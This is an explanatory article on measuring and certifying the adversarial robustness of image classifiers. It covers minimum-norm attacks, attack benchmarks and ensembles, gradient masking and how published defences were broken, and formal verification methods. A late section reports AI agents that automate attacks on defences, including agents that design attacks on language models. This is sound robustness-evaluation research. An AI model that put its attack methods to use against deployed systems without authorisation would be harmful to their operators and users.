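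Carlini and Wagner tried seven forms of the penalty, and the best gave flips about a third as far from the original image as the worst did. Penalties computed from the network's probabilities did badly, because a confident network's probabilities hardly respond to small changes. For one of these penalties, the average slope was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest flip, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large at the end. The gap between logits changes almost linearly along the way, so a penalty based on it can use one value of c throughout.

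The attack also keeps the altered image valid. It writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, so a pixel can't leave the range from 0 to 1. It then rounds pixels to the 256 levels that an image file can store. If rounding undoes a very small flip, the attack adjusts pixels one at a time until the prediction flips again. Rounding matters at this scale, since Carlini and Wagner could make the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 misclassify an image by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel.

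### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack: a radius that adjusts itself

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) avoids the search over c. Its attack alternates between updating a radius and updating the change to the input.

The attack updates the radius first. Until it has found a flip, it estimates the remaining distance with the linear formula, dividing the logit margin by the dual norm of the margin's gradient, and sets the radius to this estimate plus the length of the current change. Once it has found a flip, it adjusts the radius according to the current point. If that point is a flip, the radius shrinks by a small percentage, or to the length of the shortest flip so far if that is smaller. Otherwise, the radius grows by a small percentage.

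The attack then updates the change by taking a step of set length in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. It pulls the result back inside the radius and clips any coordinate that has left the valid range. Both the percentages and the step length shrink during the run, so the point crosses back and forth over the boundary in smaller and smaller moves.

On the same example, with a step length of 1, the attack first sets the radius to 1.25/√5 = 0.559 and reaches (0.5, 0), just as DeepFool did. Since that isn't a flip, the radius becomes 0.559 + 0.25/√2 = 0.736. The second step overshoots to (−0.207, −0.707), so the attack pulls the point back towards the original input until it is 0.736 away, at (0.423, −0.207), where f is −0.028. This is a flip, and it is slightly shorter than DeepFool's. If the attack then cuts the radius by 5%, the new radius of 0.699 is below the true radius of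 0.707, so the next point can't be a flip and the radius grows again. Pulling each point back towards the original input also changes the direction of the perturbation, which is the correction that DeepFool lacks.

An earlier attack called DDN works in much the same way but only in ℓ2, because it always rescales the change to exactly the current radius. Pintor and colleagues' method only shortens changes that exceed the radius, so it also works in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. On 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, it flipped predictions with smaller changes and in less time than existing attacks in those three norms, and it did about as well as existing attacks in ℓ2.

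Mura and colleagues later made the attack's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, and tuned them for each network to minimise the median flip length. They found shorter flips on 12 robust models. A good attack can therefore still overstate the radius if it runs with default settings.

### When only the label is visible

All these attacks need gradients. An outsider testing a commercial service may see nothing but the predicted class. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, show how to search with labels alone, in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks of this kind, describes the procedure:

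1. Add random noise to the input until the label changes.
2. Search along the line between the original and the noisy input, halving the interval each time, to find a point on the boundary.
3. Estimate which way the boundary faces at that point. The attack tries many tiny random shifts and averages them, counting a shift as positive if the label stays wrong and negative if the original label returns.
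4. Step in the estimated direction, deeper into the wrong class, and go back to step 2.

In the running example, suppose the noise moves the input from (1, 0.25) to (1, −2). The search along the line between these points finds the boundary at (1, −1), 1.25 from the original. Random shifts around that point show that the other class lies in the direction (−2, −1). A step to (0, −1.5), followed by a search back towards the original, gives a boundary point 0.745 away, so one round removes most of the excess distance.

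The third step uses the most queries. Each shift takes one query and gives only a yes or a no, and a good estimate in high dimensions takes many shifts. Chen and colleagues report that their method needs far fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks. Missing or misleading gradients can make a gradient-based search fail, but this method is still useful in those cases because it never uses gradients.

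### Scoring an attack against a pool

Since nobody knows the true radii of most networks, Cinà and colleagues judge attacks against each other. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and recorded, for every input, the shortest flip that any of them found. These shortest flips define the best known robustness curve. An attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes:

score = (box − area under the attack's curve) / (box − area under the best known curve)

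The area of the box is clean accuracy times ε₀, where ε₀ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. Both areas stop at ε₀. Suppose two attacks find flips of these lengths for four inputs, all classified correctly.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Shortest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Here ε₀ is 0.8 and the box is 1 × 0.8. The area under a curve up to 0.8 is the average length when lengths above 0.8 are counted as 0.8. This area is 0.525 for A, 0.475 for B and 0.45 for the best known flips. Subtracting each from the box's area of 0.8 leaves 0.275, 0.325 and 0.35, so A scores 0.275/0.35 = 79% and B scores 0.325/0.35 = 93%. A and B have the same mean length, 0.525, but B scores higher because its excess on the fourth input lies beyond ε₀ and doesn't count.

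A score of 100% means that no attack in the pool found a shorter flip on any input. Shorter flips may still exist, and a new attack that finds them can lower the other attacks' scores. Researchers can measure how close attacks come to a proven minimum only on small networks.

On five CIFAR-10 classifiers, σ-zero, an attack built for ℓ0, had the best average score in that norm, at 98%. PDPGD was best in ℓ1 with 93%, and DDN and APGD were nearly tied for best in ℓ2, where the top score was also 93%. In ℓ∞, APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn was best with 98%. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack was in the top five for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. DeepFool was among the worst. Its better implementation scored 41% in ℓ2, though it took less than a tenth of DDN's running time.

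Different implementations of the same attack can score very differently. APGD scored 91% in ℓ1 with its original code but 26% in the ART library, which restarted it from five random points instead of one and so used up the queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original code scored 39% and another library's version scored 97%, because the two used different losses by default. Cinà and colleagues also found implementations that crashed on certain inputs. Many attacks return the last point they visited instead of the shortest flip, so the benchmark keeps its own record of the shortest flip.

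These results suggest when to use each method. DeepFool suits a quick first look or a larger procedure that needs many rough flips, but not the final measurement. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack is a good default for a full curve in any of the four norms at about 1,000 steps per input, though σ-zero is better in ℓ0. The Carlini–Wagner attack suits a small number of inputs in ℓ2 when there is plenty of time. It was not in the top five for any norm, but it was limited to 2,000 queries, a small fraction of what its designers used. When gradients are unavailable or suspect, HopSkipJumpAttack can still produce a bound. No single attack scored 100%, so running several and keeping the shortest flip for each input gives a tighter bound than any one of them.

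### From AutoAttack to chosen ensembles

The usual way to combine attacks is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four used by RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. The third, FAB, moves along the boundary towards the original input, and the fourth, Square, uses random search without gradients. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so results from different papers are comparable. But it reports robust accuracy at only one budget and doesn't show how much a stronger search would lower that accuracy.

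In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues build ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. Their pool has seven attacks, including the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, DDN, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that adjusts its radius during the run. Most can start from five random points, and all can aim at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries.

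A greedy procedure divides a fixed total of queries among the attacks, starting with none assigned. At each step, it compares every way of giving one attack more queries, in multiples of 100, and picks the one that most raises the ensemble's average AttackBench score per added query. It repeats this until all the queries are assigned. The procedure never takes queries away from an attack, so the ensemble with 8,000 queries per input contains the one with 4,000, and the ensemble with 12,000 contains both. A user can therefore start with the smallest ensemble and extend the same run later. In ℓ∞, for instance, the 4,000-query ensemble uses 800 queries for one run of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack and 3,200 for two versions of the new APGD with restarts.

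Scionis and colleagues tested 30 classifiers trained to be robust, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each classifier and norm. They chose the ensembles on 17 of the classifiers and kept the other 13 for testing. Average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the division of queries isn't specific to the classifiers used to choose it.

The comparison with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out defences, at 12,000 queries, depends on what one measures.

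| Norm | Full curve: ensemble at least as good | Standard budget: ensemble at least as good | Mean difference in robust accuracy at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | ensemble lower by 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | ensemble lower by 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | AutoAttack lower by 0.2 points |

Lower robust accuracy is better here because it means the attack found more flips. The standard budgets on CIFAR-10 are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. On ImageNet, they are 40, 3 and 4/255, respectively.

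The ensembles are clearly stronger in ℓ2. On one ImageNet classifier, the ensemble reduced robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. In ℓ∞ at the standard budget, AutoAttack is slightly stronger, by 0.2 points on average. The ensemble tied with it on four classifiers and beat it on only one. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, averaging at most 6,691 per image against the ensemble's 12,000. AutoAttack remains the better choice for producing a single figure at 8/255 that others can compare with published rankings.

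The full-curve results favour the ensembles for two reasons that have little to do with their quality. The best known curve comes from the same pool as the ensembles, and they were chosen to maximise this score. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the points with straight lines. But the ensembles do have a practical advantage here, since a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run.

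Nested ensembles also allow an early decision about a new defence, because its measured curve can only fall as the attack gets more queries. If the curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, further queries on the new defence can't reverse that comparison. Scionis and colleagues conclude that the new defence is less robust. This is slightly too strong, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper estimate, and a different attack might lower it more.

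### Why one budget isn't enough

Scionis and colleagues then used AutoAttack to rank the defences at ten budgets. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five ranks as ε varied. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all 10 moved by at least two. A defence's rank at one budget is therefore a poor guide to its rank at another.

How much this matters depends on where the curves cross. At very small budgets, defences rank roughly by clean accuracy, so some reordering is inevitable and doesn't undermine a ranking meant for larger changes. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of defences that changed places above the standard budget, so most of the reordering in that norm happened below it. The ℓ2 ranking also includes defences trained for other norms, whose curves fall at quite different rates. The result strongly supports publishing the curve, but gives less reason to distrust every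 comparison at 8/255.

They propose to rank defences without choosing a budget ε. For each image, they find the shortest known flip against each defence and keep the longest of these. The lengths they keep form a "defence frontier". A defence's score is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier. Since the area under a robustness curve equals the mean radius, this ranks defences by their estimated mean radius. Like any mean, the score can't replace the full curve. The ranking also changes with the norm, so a defence needs a separate score for each norm.

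The pool contains only attacks that follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that a defence would therefore score too high if it hid its gradients or made them useless.

### What to report

A reader can judge a measured radius, and repeat the measurement, if a paper gives the following:

- The norm, together with the scale and valid range of the inputs. If the claim is about robustness in general, the paper should measure more than one norm.
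- The sample: how many inputs, how the researchers chose them, and whether misclassified inputs count as zero or are left out. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy of 60%, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way at 95% confidence, so a lead of one point between two defences may be chance. Using the same images for both reduces the problem.
- The full robustness curve, from clean accuracy at ε = 0 to a budget at which robust accuracy is close to zero. A curve that never gets there is a reason to suspect the attack.
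- The median length of the shortest flips found, and low percentiles such as the 5th and 10th. The median is the budget at which half the inputs flip, and a few extreme lengths don't affect it. The low percentiles describe the inputs that are easiest to flip, which an average can conceal. If misclassified inputs count as zero and clean accuracy is 85%, the 10th percentile is zero whatever the attack does, so the paper should also give percentiles for the correctly classified inputs alone.
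- Every attack in the pool, with its implementation, loss, step size, number of restarts and target classes. The lengths should come from the shortest flip that any attack found for each input, not from the attack that did best on average.
- The query cost per input, counting forward and backward passes, and the curve at two or more levels of cost. If tripling the queries still lowers the curve noticeably, the search hasn't finished and the reported radii are too large.

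## Telling a large radius from a failed search

A search for an input that changes the prediction can fail because the radius is large or because the search missed a nearby one, and the measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. With some classifiers, searches fail even though such inputs are close by, usually because the classifier's gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions. Researchers call this gradient masking.

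### How a search misses a nearby flip

Suppose a classifier has a single input x, gives class A the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), and predicts A when p is above 0.5. The boundary is at x = 0 for every positive k, so an input at x = 1 has a radius of 1. The slope of p is k × p × (1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 1.

| k | p at x = 1 | Slope of p at x = 1 | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
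| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000004 | 1 |

With k = 20, a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds p to exactly 1 and computes its slope as exactly 0. An attack that follows this slope stays at x = 1 however many steps it takes, so the classifier looks perfectly robust. The logit margin, kx, still has a slope of 20, so dividing the margin by its slope gives the correct distance, 20/20 = 1.

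Some classifiers include a step with no useful derivative. If the classifier above rounds x to the nearest tenth before computing p, p becomes a staircase, and its slope is zero almost everywhere even for k = 1. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get past such steps by running the real classifier forwards but calculating the slope as if the step returned its input unchanged. In the example, this restores the slope of 0.197 and the search can move again. The step that causes the problem can be easy to miss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a defence that computed log(exp(y)), which equals y but gives unstable gradients on a computer. Removing that step was enough to break the defence.

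Gradients can also exist but be misleading. The k-winners-take-all method keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which outputs are kept, so the score consists of small pieces with jumps between them, and the slope within one piece doesn't show how the score changes in the next.

Other defences randomly drop parts of the network or resize the image on every run. A gradient from one run may not help on the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many runs. Randomness also makes the radius harder to define, because the classifier can give different predictions for the same input. Tramèr's team found that one randomised defence had a 5% to 10% chance of misclassifying an unaltered test image, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

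Sometimes an attack fails only because the search is flawed. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) cite two defences that their designers had tested with only 7 and 10 steps of projected gradient descent. They also found that in the four most-used Python libraries, this attack returned its last point even when an earlier point had changed the prediction. An attack can also get stuck in a flat region where the prediction doesn't change, and then it fails even with an unlimited budget.

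### Defences that failed a second test

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested three defences, including MagNet, which uses networks trained to reproduce ordinary images. MagNet rejects images that these networks reproduce badly and classifies the reproductions of the rest. Its designers claimed robustness only against an attacker who doesn't know the networks' parameters. Carlini and Wagner therefore trained 32 such networks of their own, searched for image changes that fooled them, and tested the changed images on the real defence. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and all CIFAR-10 images.

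The "efficient defense" trains on noisy images and caps the outputs of the network's units, and APE-GAN cleans each image with a generative network. The existing Carlini–Wagner attack changed the classifier's prediction on every image under both defenses.

| Defence | Data set | Mean ℓ2 distance, undefended | Defended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
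| Noise and capped outputs | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.58 | 26% |
| Noise and capped outputs | CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 20% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

The attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, so these distances are longer than the robust radius. The MagNet increases are probably too large, because the attackers couldn't see the real networks and didn't tune their attack. The paper reports the 26% as 30%. On MNIST, noise alone gave a slightly longer distance, 2.66, so capping the outputs added nothing.

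Athalye's team then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven depended on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partly. The remaining two used forms of adversarial training and held up as claimed. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against input changes of up to about 8/255.

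By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks fitted to the defence in question. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless defeated all thirteen that they examined. In many cases the designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Both teams report large falls in robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | What hindered the search | Accuracy claimed | After a fitted attack |
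|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Colour values become rows of zeros and ones | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Gradients vanish in a long image-cleaning procedure | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Each run transforms the image differently | 33% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | The score has many small jumps | 50% | 0.16% |

The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all used attacks of 20 to 40 steps. The attack fitted to this defence took 100 steps and averaged over 20,000 random shifts of the image at each step, for a total of two million shifts per image. A general benchmark that allows 2,000 queries would not run such an attack. Adding a defence to adversarial training can also do harm, since adversarial training alone did better than either combination in the table.

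An attack fitted to a defence may need a new objective as well as better gradients. One of the thirteen defences rejected images whose scores changed unusually when it added noise, and its designers reported that it detected 71% of attacks. Attacks that maximise the loss produced suspiciously confident predictions, while attacks that seek the smallest change that flips the prediction ended so close to the boundary that noise undid the flip. Tramèr's team instead made the altered image's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class, and averaged over the noise. Every altered image then fooled the classifier, and the defence detected none of them.

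### Automated attempts in 2025 and 2026

Tramèr's team concluded that nobody could automate fitted attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this by giving AI agents the code of 51 defence implementations from 46 papers, with 1,000 images for each. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its original level. The best agent on this set, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded against 11 of the 51. An agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against only 6 of them, but against 18 of 24 other defences that a teaching course had rewritten to be easy to analyse.

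Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. The Claude 3.7 agent got 31 of the 51 defences to classify images in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step gradient attack worked on 13, and a multi-step attack on 11. No agent defeated any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of TensorFlow. When the gradients were masked, the agent never found the right remedy. Agents have improved much since early 2025, so these counts probably understate what current agents could do. The counts are also a poor measure of the defences, because an agent that can't run the code has not tested the classifier.

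More recent work on automated attacks concerns language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attack programs written by people work best against image defences, while skilled people still outdo automated attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents, working without human help, designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It proposes making such automated research the minimum standard for testing a defence. The agents' success weakens the claim that automation is impossible, but it doesn't show that agents can defeat image defences with masked gradients.

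### Checks, and what a failure means

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues and the warning signs from Athalye and colleagues suggest several checks on a measured radius, most of which need only a few extra runs.

- Robust accuracy must fall to zero at a large enough budget. With pixels between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker turn any image into any other, so every classifier that predicts more than one class must fail. At 0.5, every image can become the same grey picture, so at most one class can survive, or 10% of a balanced ten-class test set. If accuracy stays higher, the search is faulty. There is a similar limit in ℓ2: the median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with another label is below 9, so a median radius above 9 is impossible.
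- Doubling the number of steps should leave robust accuracy almost unchanged. If accuracy falls, the search hadn't finished. If it rises, the attack is probably discarding flips that it found earlier. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 100 to 1,000 gradient steps are usually enough, though some defences have needed a million. The saturated classifier with k = 20 would pass this check, because an attack that can't move gets the same result after 10 steps or 10,000.
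- Robust accuracy must not rise with the budget, and a multi-step attack must do at least as well as a single step. Otherwise the attack is getting stuck or its step size is wrong.
- Label-only attacks should not find flips that gradient attacks miss, because they have less information. If they do so on more than a few inputs, masked gradients are the likely cause. The same applies to random sampling: if 100,000 random changes within the budget include a flip where the gradient attack found none, the gradient attack needs repair. Randomised classifiers can defeat label-only attacks too, so those need averaging over many runs.
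- Flips found on another model should not work better than a direct search. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its designers' own results, where flips transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67% while the direct attack left it at 80%. Passing means less, since Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time.
- A second family of attacks should give similar distances for the same inputs. If it finds much shorter flips, the first attack was too weak. Two versions of projected gradient descent don't count as two families, because the same bad gradient would mislead both.

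Another check is to plant a flip and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for one image at a time:

1. Sample some altered images well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the network as it is, except for its last layer. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner images in one class and the images at the limit in another.
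3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every image at the limit is a known flip. Run the original attack on this modified classifier and record whether it finds any flip.
4. Try the same number of random changes, to make sure that the test isn't too easy.

The original tests of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two with stronger attacks. A failure means the measurement is unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. A defence whose test passes may still be weak, since the attack may find the planted flip but miss one in the original classifier.

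A defence can mask its gradients and still pass every check. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat checks for five common warning signs as a sufficient test.

### Why a search can refute a radius but not establish one

Suppose a paper claims a robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 images. If a quick attack leaves only 500 of them correctly classified, robust accuracy is at most 50% and the claim is false. Anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the altered images. If the attack leaves 600, we know only that robust accuracy is at most 60%, and another attack may lower that bound.

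Trying every possible change isn't feasible. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may move by at most one of its 256 levels, there are up to 3^3,072 altered images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A search covers a tiny fraction of them, and misleading gradients can steer it away from the images that change the classifier's prediction.

Even if a stronger attack shows that a defended classifier's radius is smaller than stated, the defence may still have increased it, because the radius measured before the defence was also only an upper bound. A fair comparison therefore needs an equally strong attack on the undefended classifier.

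Failed attacks are evidence of a large radius when capable people have tried hard to break a defence and have published their methods. Adversarial training is trusted more than most defences because it has held up better under such attempts. But that trust depends on how good the attempts were, and only a proof can rule out a nearby input that changes the prediction but that nobody has found.

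## Proving that no flip lies nearby

A search tests one altered input at a time, but a proof has to cover every input within some distance. The three main methods are to write the network as a set of constraints and show that no flip satisfies them, to bound how fast the scores can change as the input moves, and to average the predictions over random noise. Each gives a certified radius, though averaging certifies the averaged classifier rather than the original.

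### A network as a set of constraints

Most networks that people verify use ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs h = max(0, z), so it is linear on either side of zero. We can therefore express the search for a flip within ε as a set of equations and inequalities: the input lies within ε of x, every neuron obeys its formula, and some rival class scores higher than the predicted one. Any input that satisfies them all is a flip, and if there is none, the robust radius is at least ε. Repeating this check in a binary search over values of ε narrows the interval containing the radius as far as time allows.

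A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the difficulty:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x + 2), margin = 6 + h₁ − 2h₂

At x = 0 the margin is 2. For x above 0 the margin is 2 − x, so the prediction flips just past x = 2. For x below 0 the margin never drops below 2, so the robust radius at x = 0 is 2. When a classifier has thousands of inputs, nobody can read the radius off a graph like this.

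Interval bounds, the proof method that needs the least computation, track only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. With ε = 1.5, x lies between −1.5 and 1.5, h₁ between 0 and 1.5, and h₂ between 0.5 and 3.5. The lower bound on the margin is then 6 + 0 − 2 × 3.5 = −1, which is negative and so does not rule out a flip. For any ε up to 2, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 2 − 2ε, so interval bounds can certify a radius of only 1, half the true value. They are loose because they combine h₁ = 0, which requires x to be 0 or less, with h₂ = 3.5, which requires x to be 1.5, and no single input meets both conditions.

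Splitting the first neuron into its two linear cases removes the looseness. The second neuron needs no split because x + 2 is positive throughout, so h₂ = x + 2.

| Case | h₁ | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from −1.5 to 0 | 0 | 2 − 2x | 2 |
| x from 0 to 1.5 | x | 2 − x | 0.5 |

Both lowest margins are positive, so no flip exists within 1.5. This proof works because it keeps the formulas for h₁ and h₂. Using separate ranges for them in the second case would give −1 again. Bisection can now continue between 1.5 and 3, since x = 3 has a margin of −1 and is a flip. There is still a flip within 2.25, but at 1.875 the proof succeeds with a lowest margin of 0.125, so the radius lies between 1.875 and 2.25.

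### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, hand the splitting to a general-purpose solver. If l and u are the lowest and highest values that z can take within the budget, they describe a neuron by

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × a, h ≤ z − l × (1 − a), where a is 0 or 1

Setting the switch a to 1 forces h = z, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The solver searches for switch settings and input values that together produce a flip, or shows that there are none. It can also minimise the length of the change directly, which gives the robust radius without bisection.

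A neuron needs a switch only if its sum can be either positive or negative within the budget. Such a neuron is called unstable, and in the example only the first neuron is. Each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so 100 of them give about 10^30. Deciding whether a flip exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Many individual questions are still easy to decide because a small budget leaves most neurons stable.

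Tight ranges for z therefore save a lot of computation. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval bounds and use a slower, tighter calculation only for neurons whose sign remains unclear. They also calculate the ranges only over inputs within the budget. On one MNIST network with ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, the average image took 3.5 seconds, and at least half the images needed no search over switches. When they calculated the ranges over all valid images instead, the average rose to 58 seconds. This network was trained with a method designed to make proofs easier. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the same approach is much slower on normally trained networks.

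With these savings, Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. They were also the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. For 4.38% of the test images, the classifier was already wrong or they found a flip. They proved that every other image had no flip within that distance, so robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%.

### Faster proofs that can fail

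Mixed-integer programming is a complete method, which means that, given enough time, it either proves that an input is robust or finds a flip. An incomplete method may do neither, however long it runs, and its failure to find a proof isn't evidence of a flip. A complete method can also leave the question open if it runs out of time.

Many incomplete methods relax the ReLU. If the switch a may take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities allow h to lie anywhere from max(0, z) to u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1.5 and u = 1.5, a neuron whose sum is 0 outputs 0 in the real network but may output up to 0.75 in the relaxed one. Without either-or choices, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The relaxed network allows every output the real one can produce, so a positive lowest margin proves that no flip lies nearby. A negative one may come from outputs that the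 real network never produces. The relaxation still gives the correct 0.5 in the two-neuron example, but in a deep network the slack in one layer widens the ranges in the next.

Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of published methods, all of which relax each layer separately, can never beat the tightest relaxation of that kind. They spent more than 22 CPU-years computing this relaxation for networks trained normally and robustly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its certified radii in ℓ∞ were only slightly larger than those of a method that needs much less computation. Projected gradient descent consistently found flips at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, so if the attack finds a flip at 0.10, the best proof of this kind certifies a radius between 0.02 and 0.067.

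Part of that gap comes from loose proofs. Where Salman and colleagues had exact answers from mixed-integer programming, the relaxation's bounds fell well short of those too. Better solvers for the same relaxation can't remove this looseness. A tighter proof has to split neurons into cases, relax several neurons jointly, or use a different kind of relaxation.

Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that come with a proof, also depends on the method used. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) give an MNIST example in which attacks show that robust accuracy is at most 48%. A fast linear relaxation certified 14% of the inputs, and a tighter but slower semidefinite relaxation certified 22%. Running the fast method first and the slower one on the remaining inputs certified 36%, and took 72 minutes instead of 156. In theory the tighter method should have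 certified everything that the looser one did, but its solver often failed to converge. Robust accuracy therefore lies between 36% and 48%, but the semidefinite relaxation alone would have put the lower bound at 22%.

### Branch and bound, and the networks it can handle

Branch and bound combines cheap relaxations with splitting. It works as follows:

1. Calculate a quick lower bound on the margin over all allowed changes. If it is positive, stop, because the input is certified.
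2. Otherwise, split the problem in two, usually by fixing one unstable neuron to be on in one half and off in the other.
3. Bound each half, drop any half with a positive bound, and keep splitting the rest.
4. If a concrete flip turns up on the way, stop and return it.

In the two-neuron example, interval bounds fail at first and one split finishes the proof. The leading program of this kind, α,β-CROWN, runs many such bounds in parallel on a graphics processor. It came first in the annual verification competition described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and won again the next year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how many questions the best program settled, either with a proof or with a counterexample:

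| Task | Networks | Time per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 45, with 300 neurons and 5 inputs each | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Hard cases from networks trained to be certified | 6, for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |

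Progress on the smallest networks is clear. In 2019, Salman and colleagues wrote that the exact program Reluplex could take several hours to find the shortest flip for a single input on an ACAS Xu-sized network. The other two rows understate how well the programs do on typical images, because the people who set those tasks removed easy images or deliberately included hard ones.

SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, shows what splitting adds. It runs projected gradient descent and then tries a relaxation, without any splitting. On the CIFAR-100 questions, it found 33 flips, as did α,β-CROWN, but it found no proofs, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. An ordinary attack could find every flip that any program found there, and nearly all the extra effort went into the proofs.

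Results on whole test sets give a better idea of how many inputs remain undecided. For one CIFAR-10 network, trained to be certified at 2/255 in ℓ∞, α,β-CROWN certified 60.3% of 10,000 test images and left 14.3% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Robust accuracy is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%. For a network of the same design trained for 8/255, it certified 34.6% and left 1.3% undecided. That network's robust accuracy is known to within about a percentage point, but its clean accuracy is only 57.7%. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time. Run one after another, those checks alone would take 35 days.

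The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 2026 tasks include VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. The competition's two vision transformers are a more complicated kind of network but have at most 76,000 parameters, and the questions about them use a budget of 1/255. Complete verification at the usual budgets is realistic for networks with up to a few million parameters, especially if their training made proofs easier. The report contains no evidence that it is routine for much larger networks.

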